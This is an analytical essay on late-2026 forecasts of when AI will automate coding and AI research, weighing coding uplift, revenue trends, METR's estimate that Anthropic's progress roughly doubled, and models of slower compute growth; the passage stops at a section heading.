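The full model puts AC at 32x in its median case. Kokotajlo uses 20x because the model leaves out the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Choosing 20x instead of 32x changes the date by only two to five months. For time horizons, one expert's 80% range for the level needed for a superhuman coder covered eight doublings, almost twice the distance from 2x to 20x. Uplift is clearly the better measure for defining the target.

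Its weakness is the starting level. With a five-month doubling time and a target of 20x, these are the dates for different estimates of uplift in August 2026:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Source of the estimate | AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Bottom of the range in a METR study | spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | Top of that range | May 2029 |
| 1.7x | Ryan Greenblatt, for all AI research labour | August 2028 |
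| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

Subtracting one from the uplift to get the gain magnifies small differences when uplift is low. A 1.2x uplift is a gain of 0.2, five times the 0.04 gain at 1.04x, so two results that look almost identical in a study of programmers' speed imply dates a year apart.

The low figures in the table are probably both outdated and too low. METR published them in February, and at Kokotajlo's growth rate the gain would have more than doubled by August. METR also believes it underestimated the uplift, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo therefore treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. Greenblatt's estimate covers research as a whole, so the figure for coding alone should be higher.

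### Can staff judge their own speed-up?

The growth rate comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI speeds them up. Their estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain over 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months.

Lifland and colleagues considered this too fast to extrapolate because the later survey followed the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-run capability trend. They instead used the date when the trend would have reached that level, which lengthens the period from seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised the doubling time further, to five months, in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that progress had been slower. The May 2028 date uses this five-month figure, so it depends on their impressions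 as well as on the corrected survey.

The forecasters accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that the bias affects the growth rate only if it has been increasing. This is correct if staff overstate the gain above 1x by the same factor every time, because the growth rate is then right even though the reported levels are wrong. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x in August implies that the 4x reported in April overstated that gain at least threefold. If the earlier answer of 1.25x was equally exaggerated, the true figure at that time was about 1.08x, which is within the range METR measured.

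But employees could easily have exaggerated more by April. They were using AI for much more of their work by then, and many had presumably stopped doing the same tasks without it, so they had less to compare with. If the earlier answer was accurate and the true uplift in April was 2x, the gain doubled only twice. Applying the same correction for Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of a little over six months and puts AC in autumn 2028.

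Randomised experiments can check such reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

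The pilot compares two models with each other and has no group working without AI, so it can't show the total uplift, but it can show how fast uplift grew if we assume a figure for the older model. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast, so the gain rose from 0.5 to 1.7 in four months, doubling every 2.3 months. If Opus 4.6 made them twice as fast, the gain doubled every three months. Both rates are faster than Kokotajlo assumes, so at face value the pilot supports the rapid growth found in the surveys. However, the pilot was small and tested only one task, speeding up a script, where AI can test each change immediately. Uplift may have grown much less on work where changes take longer to test.

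Neither the amount of code changed nor the number of experiments run can stand in for uplift. In November a second report under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), tracked agent usage, code and experiments inside the company. On the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads its charts as showing about eight times as much code changed per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 doubts that lines of code track productivity closely. Experiments are closer to what a research company wants, but a shortage of computing power could limit their number even if every researcher worked much faster.

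Averages also hide large differences between people. Fortune reported in September that a few OpenAI users seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them more sparingly and hesitantly. A company's uplift therefore depends partly on how quickly most people adopt the habits of those few, so it could rise for a while even without better models.

By November, Anthropic's employees were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x from internal models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) similarly estimates about 10x, working backwards from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Cotra calls the estimate, which covers research labour as a whole, very uncertain. A 10x uplift in research labour is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside. This is far more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because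 ten people rarely get ten times as much done.

If coding uplift was 12x in November, it was less than one doubling short of 20x, and the simple model puts AC in early March 2027. If staff still overstated the gain threefold, the true uplift was 4.7x, and the model puts AC in October 2027. The date now depends as much on the current level of uplift as on its growth rate, and outsiders have no direct measurement of Anthropic's level.

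### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue has the opposite strengths, because it is counted in dollars and customers have a reason not to pay for help they don't get. By the group's April update, Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current income scaled up to a full year) had grown tenfold a year for several years. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in early February, nine months after its release.

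The forecasters relate the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead of extrapolating revenue directly over time. They find that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it has just achieved AC, and use the corresponding ECI value. Using ECI lets the forecast account for a slowdown in data-centre construction or faster research thanks to AI. They expect revenue growth to slow soon, and their median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year.

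The date for AC depends on a guess about the revenue level it corresponds to. If that level is ten times current revenue, AC arrives in 12 months if revenue grows at a constant tenfold a year, 14 months at sevenfold and 17 months at fivefold. If it is a hundred times current revenue, all three figures double. At these growth rates, raising the target tenfold delays AC by at least a year, and a tenfold error in the guess is hard to rule out.

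An AI can meet the definition of an automated coder (AC) without having any customers. A company could use an AC internally for months before selling it, or earn enormous sums from AI that falls short of one. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for serving customers. If Anthropic moved chips from research to serving customers, its revenue would rise with no change in its models, and the revenue method would give an earlier date for AC. The forecasters try to allow for this in their inputs, but only by intuition. Partly for this reason, they give uplift the most weight of the three methods.

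### Is the agreement independent evidence?

In August, forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave quite similar dates for AC. This surprised the forecasters, who took it as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast is robust. Kokotajlo went further and called the three results independent, saying he had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates.

The three current measurements are independent in that an error in one would not carry over to the other two. METR's clean tasks can't inflate Anthropic's sales, and an employee's optimism about AI doesn't affect METR's scores.

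The three methods share most of their other inputs. Each method estimates only how much effective compute AC requires, and a single model then calculates when AI companies will reach that amount. A mistake about future chip supply or algorithmic progress would therefore shift all three dates together. The capability trend also links the methods, because the group uses Anthropic's version of the ECI to correct the growth of uplift and Epoch AI's version to predict revenue. The same few Claude models also account for the recent rise in all three quantities.

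The forecasters also chose the target levels. Someone who has spent years forecasting AC and expects it in 2028 is likely to find a 20x uplift or a one-year horizon reasonable if it fits that date. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

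The agreement is therefore good evidence that Kokotajlo's beliefs are consistent with each other, and only weak evidence that they are right. The group's own forecasts differ much more from person to person. These are the dates by which each forecaster gave AC a 10%, 50% and 90% chance in August, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
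| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same methods and had access to the same data, but their medians span 26 months. Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the May 2028 date from the simple uplift calculation, mainly because the full model includes AI speeding up its own development. Lifland set his overall forecast later than the model's output to allow for a shortage of training data and for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

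## Faster progress when AI does AI research

Extending a trend to 2027 normally assumes that researchers will keep improving AI at the pace that produced the trend. If AI does part of the research, better AI can raise that pace. Researchers then find more efficient algorithms sooner. Those algorithms lead to better AI, which speeds up the research again.

This loop does not necessarily make progress keep accelerating, because research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles a company's research effort. If each generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, so progress accelerates, as on a superexponential curve where each doubling is shorter than the last. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, it takes 25% longer than the one before, despite the researchers' better tools.

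Until late 2026, forecasters mostly had to guess how much AI progress speeds up when AI does AI research. On 5 November, METR published an estimate for Anthropic. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts into 2027, largely because of that estimate.

### Why staff must speed up far more than progress does

Suppose AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year. At 1.7 times that pace, it would grow 68-fold (12^1.7). AI assistants don't speed up the construction of data centres, so training compute would still grow only fourfold, and algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 17-fold. On a logarithmic scale, going from threefold to 17-fold a year means algorithmic progress is 2.6 times as fast.

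Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them more compute. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. In this model, making algorithmic progress 2.6 times as fast through labour alone takes nearly seven times as much labour.

The table shows the results of this calculation for other speed-ups. The lower figure in each range applies if algorithmic efficiency normally grows sixfold a year, and the higher figure applies if it normally grows threefold.

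| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.5x to 1.7x | 2.3x to 2.8x |
| 1.7x | 2.2x to 2.6x | 5.0x to 6.7x |
| 2x | 2.8x to 3.3x | 7.7x to 10.6x |
| 3x | 4.5x to 5.5x | 21x to 31x |

Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes 4x to 9x the labour, a range that allows for some of the speed-up having other causes. These figures describe people working faster, not companies hiring more of them. Ryan Greenblatt calls this "serial labour acceleration" in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. At 4x, Anthropic's AI would be as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI. Greenblatt thought at the time that Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached 4x.

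AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the faster pace, because researchers use up good ideas sooner while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the uplift needed at Anthropic had risen to about 10x.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave them data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, staffing and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

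METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and remove any non-public information from the published report. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free access to their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

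Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence of faster progress is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's chart shows it rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). METR estimates that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, that interval puts the later rate between 22 and 42.

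The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't rule out an acceleration of just 10%.

The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the company's estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. With only the public models, the data could also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible because they continue the faster trend after that jump. But when METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its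 models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed substantially in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though Anthropic redacted the evidence for this.

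Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

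Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

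Anthropic's own estimates had been close to METR's for some time. In August, it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. The agreement makes it less likely that METR misread the data, but Anthropic supplied the data for both estimates.

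### Six routes to a date

Lifland and colleagues convert METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). They then use six methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
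| Extending the uplift gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | sometime in 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

**Research taste.** This method extends AI's skill at choosing experiments in a straight line, at the recent, faster rate of progress. It reaches the level of an SAR in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Both dates depend on the recent rate continuing, but not on automation increasing it further, since the method assumes that it won't.

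The forecasters get the latest of the six dates by assuming that the labour uplift Anthropic's staff report will keep growing exponentially. They think this date could be too late, because uplift may grow faster than exponentially and the method ignores the effect of further automation. It could also be too early, because staff may exaggerate the uplift.

Anthropic has published a graph showing what share of its research tasks are at each level of automation. Extending the trend gives an SAR in late 2027, again assuming no further acceleration. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used the same data to project that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

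If AI contributed little to research a year ago and contributes a lot now, recent points of capability must have multiplied uplift (the speed-up from AI) by more than earlier points did. The method assumes that this multiplier per point keeps rising in a straight line, which gives December 2027 if the staff reports are accurate. If AI was doing no meaningful research a year ago, the whole speed-up happened within twelve months, so the multiplier rises more steeply and the date is July 2027.

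Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. An SAR would have to come before superintelligence.

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model, which also simulates how automation changes the pace of progress. The group ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of those runs reach an SAR by February 2027.

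The filter works only by discarding combinations of inputs that produce too little acceleration, so most of the remaining combinations have more capable AI or a stronger loop. In the median remaining run, AI in September 2026 already has the research taste of a median human researcher. The date is earlier than the one from the simple taste extrapolation mainly for this reason, and also because the full model includes further automation.

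The forecasters also tried adding a second condition, that the speed-up had been 1.2x in May 2026. This moves the date later. A rise from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November is rapid, but most runs that reach 1.7x in November were growing even faster, and the second condition removes them.

As a simplified example, a rise in the speed-up from 1.2x in May to 1.7x increases the gain over 1x from 0.2 to 0.7, which is a doubling every 3.3 months. At that rate, three further doublings would take ten months. If the speed-up in May had been only 1.1x, the gain would have grown sevenfold, doubling every 2.1 months, and three further doublings would take a little over six months. A difference of 0.1x in May, which no outsider could have measured, therefore moves the date by more than three months.

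### What the 4% means

In August, Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Others were also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year.

Filtering treats METR's 1.7x estimate as a fact, though it is much less certain. Suppose METR would be five times as likely to report an acceleration of this size if it were real as if it were not. Someone who initially gave the acceleration a 4% probability should then raise that to about 17%. If METR would be twenty times as likely to report it, the probability rises to 45%. In either case, a forecaster who trusted the August model should still give substantial weight to the slower runs, all of which the filtered date of February 2027 leaves out.

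A forecaster can also conclude, as Lifland and colleagues do, that the August model was wrong. This is reasonable because Anthropic's internal estimates had been near 2x since the summer. Lifland and colleagues looked for faulty inputs and missing mechanisms but reached no firm conclusion. If the model was wrong for unknown reasons, the few runs that matched November may have done so for the wrong reasons, and their later dates deserve less trust.

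Outsiders can partly check the filter's assumption about taste. Models designed no useful evaluations in METR's November tests, and AI does not yet make major contributions to the core of model training on its own. Both findings are hard to reconcile with AI having had a median researcher's taste in September. The models METR tested may have been weaker than Anthropic's internal ones, and designing evaluations is only one kind of research. Still, the findings are a good reason to put less weight on February 2027 than on the later dates.

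The six methods also share much of their evidence. Most of them use METR's estimate, the staff's reports or Anthropic's automation graph. The group also used the filtered model to judge which settings for the taste extrapolation were plausible. If Anthropic's progress has accelerated less than METR believes, most of the dates are too early.

### One company and one year

METR's estimate covers only one company, Anthropic, and compares a single year with the year and a half before it. METR notes that the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it is. Part of the change may also come from Anthropic catching up on the methods behind OpenAI's 2024 acceleration.

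This problem affects the figure for all developers less. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution is about 1.3x, which is at the top of the range Greenblatt expected. According to the table above, a labour uplift of less than threefold is enough to produce that contribution. On that reading, the evidence from late 2026 roughly matches Greenblatt's forecast and gives little reason to move the dates by years.

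However, an SAR needs to appear at only one company. If Anthropic really is improving at twice its old rate while others are not, averaging it with its competitors understates the rate that matters most for the forecast. The all-developer figure is useful for checking whether the measurement is inflated, but it is a poor estimate of how fast the leading company is improving.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, raises two other explanations. Mythos may have been a larger model trained on more compute than Anthropic's trend implied, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to trend. Anthropic may also optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks. METR's confidence about training compute and the later unreleased models both count against the first explanation.

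Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, adds Google DeepMind as a counterexample. In the spring, its best public model was far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but by November its new Gemini models had caught up on benchmarks. If strong internal models were decisive, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. This is good evidence against a runaway lead so far, but weaker evidence about how fast the frontier is advancing. DeepMind could also have caught up by other means, and it may still trail on unreleased models.

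### Compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli considers this gap a major problem. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more chips, so Anthropic very likely did.

Under Greenblatt's formula (labour^0.55 × compute^0.45), experiment compute at twice its trend level would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. After allowing for this kind of growth, Tadepalli attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%.

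The labour uplift required depends heavily on experiment compute. Suppose the pace of overall progress has doubled and algorithmic efficiency normally grows sixfold a year. Algorithmic progress then has to be 2.8 times as fast as normal. With Greenblatt's exponents, that requires a labour uplift of 6.4x if experiment compute is on trend, 3.6x if it is at twice the trend, and 2.1x if it is at four times the trend. Outsiders don't know which compute level applies to Anthropic.

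The dates depend on how much each cause contributed to the acceleration. AI's contribution should grow as models improve, but a company can shift chips from other work to experiments only until it has none left to shift. After that, its experiment compute can grow no faster than its total compute. If half of the acceleration came from such a shift, extending all of it into 2027 overstates how quickly the feedback loop between better AI and faster research will strengthen.

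### How much faster are the researchers?

The 12x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported comes from informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli tests such figures by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. In Greenblatt's model, a 7x labour uplift multiplies research output by 2.9 (7^0.55), and so does an elevenfold increase in experiment compute. A company with a 7x uplift should therefore prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI. It should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers, because adding people raises output less than making the existing ones faster. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement, and no one has published their answers.

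OpenAI did ask its researchers a similar question. The median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, this implies an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. The 1.3x is too low as an estimate of total uplift because it leaves out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. But it is a fair rough guide to the uplift added since late 2025, which is the relevant figure for whether progress has accelerated over that period.

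Other evidence falls between 1.3x and 12x. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone under all the standard economic models he tried. The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

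The gains people report from AI also depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. In a survey by METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work. Anthropic's polls asked about speed, so if the same gap exists there, a reported 12x speedup would mean considerably less than a 12x increase in research output.

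An uplift of a few times therefore seems easier to defend than 10x. According to the table, an uplift of 2.3x to 2.8x is enough for AI to speed up progress 1.3-fold, but not 1.7-fold. METR's redacted evidence may support the higher figure, and METR's staff, who have seen it, thought an overall speedup of 2x more likely than 1.3x. Readers can't examine that evidence, so they have to decide how much to trust the staff's judgement.

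### Whether the loop keeps strengthening

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The details of METR's analysis are redacted.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three steps and considers what the assessment adds to each. Davidson now considers the step from better AI to more research labour much stronger, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. Davidson's view of the step from labour to total research effort has changed less. A doubling of progress without a compute shortage rules out the strictest views, on which extra labour would already be almost useless, but compute could still become the bottleneck at a higher uplift. Some algorithms also help only at larger training scales, although Davidson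 expects this to slow progress only slightly.

The last step is from research effort to better AI. Progress did become faster, and Davidson argues that if AI added little labour, as sceptics believe, ordinary research effort must have produced more than anyone expected. That would also be a reason to expect shorter timelines, unless the extra progress came from a one-time gain. Overall, Davidson sees strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

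Judgement is harder to assess than compute because AECI mostly contains tasks with clear goals and checkable answers. Even if an AI can implement ten experiments in an afternoon, someone still has to decide which ten are worth running. As long as people make that choice, their time limits the whole process. The taste extrapolation addresses this, but it assumes that taste has improved in step with measured capability.

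The group also gives a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment doesn't bear on this further step. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI may automate AI research, but they expect progress in other fields to depend on data that companies can't collect quickly, such as examples of good work in other professions. The AI Futures Model treats the further step as a matter of doing more AI research, and none of the measurements at Anthropic test that assumption.

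Even forecasters who accept most of METR's findings differ on the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

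## What slower compute growth would do to the dates

Even if AI speeds up research, limits on power, chips and capital may slow the growth of compute before 2030. How much that would delay the dates depends on whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate with less new compute to test them on. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress would slow too, and in its model one milestone arrives seven years later.

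### From compute growth to horizon growth

Growth rates in this model are in doublings per year, so fourfold annual growth is a rate of 2 and twofold growth is a rate of 1.

The model first assumes that an AI's time horizon depends only on its effective compute:

horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

F can be any smooth function at this stage. What matters is its sensitivity, the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, so doubling effective compute multiplies the horizon by 2^0.454, or 1.37. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold and the horizon 3.3-fold, which is a doubling every seven months. (This agreement with METR's long-run trend doesn't test the model, because the researchers worked out the 3.5 from that trend.)

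For algorithms, they use a standard economic model of research:

yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1−β) × (experiment compute)^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The formula leaves out researchers' labour, on the assumption that compute is the bottleneck. Dividing both sides by efficiency shows that its growth rate is proportional to (experiment compute)^λ / efficiency^β. That rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which gives

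growth rate of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experiment compute

If experiment compute starts to grow more slowly, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, and efficiency gains shrink until the two grow at the same rate again. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of this adjustment takes only months.

They then assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's R&D compute, which excludes the compute for serving customers. Every growth rate in the model is now a multiple of the growth rate of R&D compute:

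growth rate of horizon = sensitivity × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so the sensitivity of horizons to compute must also have been constant, which makes F a power law. If F stays a power law, the horizon's growth rate will stay proportional to compute's.

For example, if compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, compute doubles once a year instead of twice, so a horizon that was doubling every 4 months would double every 8. If compute stops growing altogether, the horizon eventually stops growing too.

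### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. The slope should also be the same for every set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained at several sizes with nearly the same methods. They inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

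After allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the 30 data points. The points cover about four orders of magnitude in compute but level off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest model. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

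A curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better, at 97%. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive, both for this reason and because they had only two families. More fundamentally, the experiment holds algorithms fixed, so it tests only the link from training compute to horizon. It can't show whether algorithmic progress slows when growth in experiment compute does, and that assumption accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown.

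### The projected delays

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and colleagues projected OpenAI's compute from the company's spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. After 2030, it keeps growing at the rate of the forecasts' final year.

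| Target | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% success, with diminishing returns | 7 years |

Slower compute growth delays harder targets more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so when the slowdown begins it has further to grow to reach a given length.

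The delays also give a rough estimate of how severe the slowdown is. Going from a one-week to a one-month horizon takes about two doublings, or 14 months at the seven-month rate. The projection adds two years, so each doubling takes about 19 months, and the horizon grows at a little over a third of its old rate. The paper's chart has OpenAI's R&D compute and horizon growing about equally fast until 2025, at roughly 3.3-fold a year, so compute must be growing only about 1.5-fold a year during the slowdown. Better chips would provide close to that if the budget hardly grew. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the same problem, similarly puts compute growth at 1.4-fold a year once funding can't rise any further.

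### The same slowdown at the pace of 2026

Horizons have grown much faster since the paper came out, so less of the growth needed to reach each target would fall in the slow period. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026 and assumes growth falls to a third of its previous rate in January 2028.

| Doubling time until 2028 | Work-month at 80%, no slowdown | Delay | Work-year at 80%, no slowdown | Delay |
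|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | April 2030 | 54 months | May 2032 | 105 months |
| 4 months | June 2028 | 12 months | September 2029 | 40 months |
| 3.6 months | March 2028 | 6 months | April 2029 | 32 months |

The seven-year delay for one-month tasks shrinks to between six months and a year. This is partly due to the higher starting point, since the delay is only four and a half years even in the seven-month row. At 50% success there is no delay, because AI reaches one-month tasks in 2027, before compute growth slows.

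Kokotajlo requires the work-year level for an Automated Coder. At the four-month doubling time that he and his colleagues adopted for his forecast, the slowdown moves the date for that level from September 2029 to early 2033. The delay grows by two months for each month earlier the slowdown comes.

### How much compute growth might slow

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since the forecast in the paper. In February it gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030, and a July presentation listed $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July figure includes infrastructure, so some of the increase may reflect a change of definition.

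Even the larger total implies slower growth than today's. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Spending that starts at that level has to grow 1.64-fold a year to total $856 billion over five years. If computing per dollar keeps improving 49% a year, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year, compared with 4.5-fold if spending kept growing threefold, as it has recently. In the compute-bound model, the slower growth lengthens a 3.6-month doubling time to six months on average, or to seven months with the February total.

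These totals include the cost of serving customers, which the model leaves out. In an earlier projection that The Decoder summarised, training made up nearly $440 billion of $665 billion. If that share holds steady, R&D compute grows as fast as the total. A company could also raise the share it spends on training, but with a sensitivity of 0.454, quadrupling training compute without changing the algorithms multiplies the horizon by only 1.9, which is less than one doubling.

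Whitfill and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Its reasoning is that investors want to see returns on one round of spending before they pay for a much larger one, and larger rounds take longer to build. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

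That slowdown has not appeared yet. OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the argument, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at threefold in November 2026. The argument is mainly about larger investments than companies had made by then, so it could still be right about 2028 or 2029.

### The constant rate no longer holds

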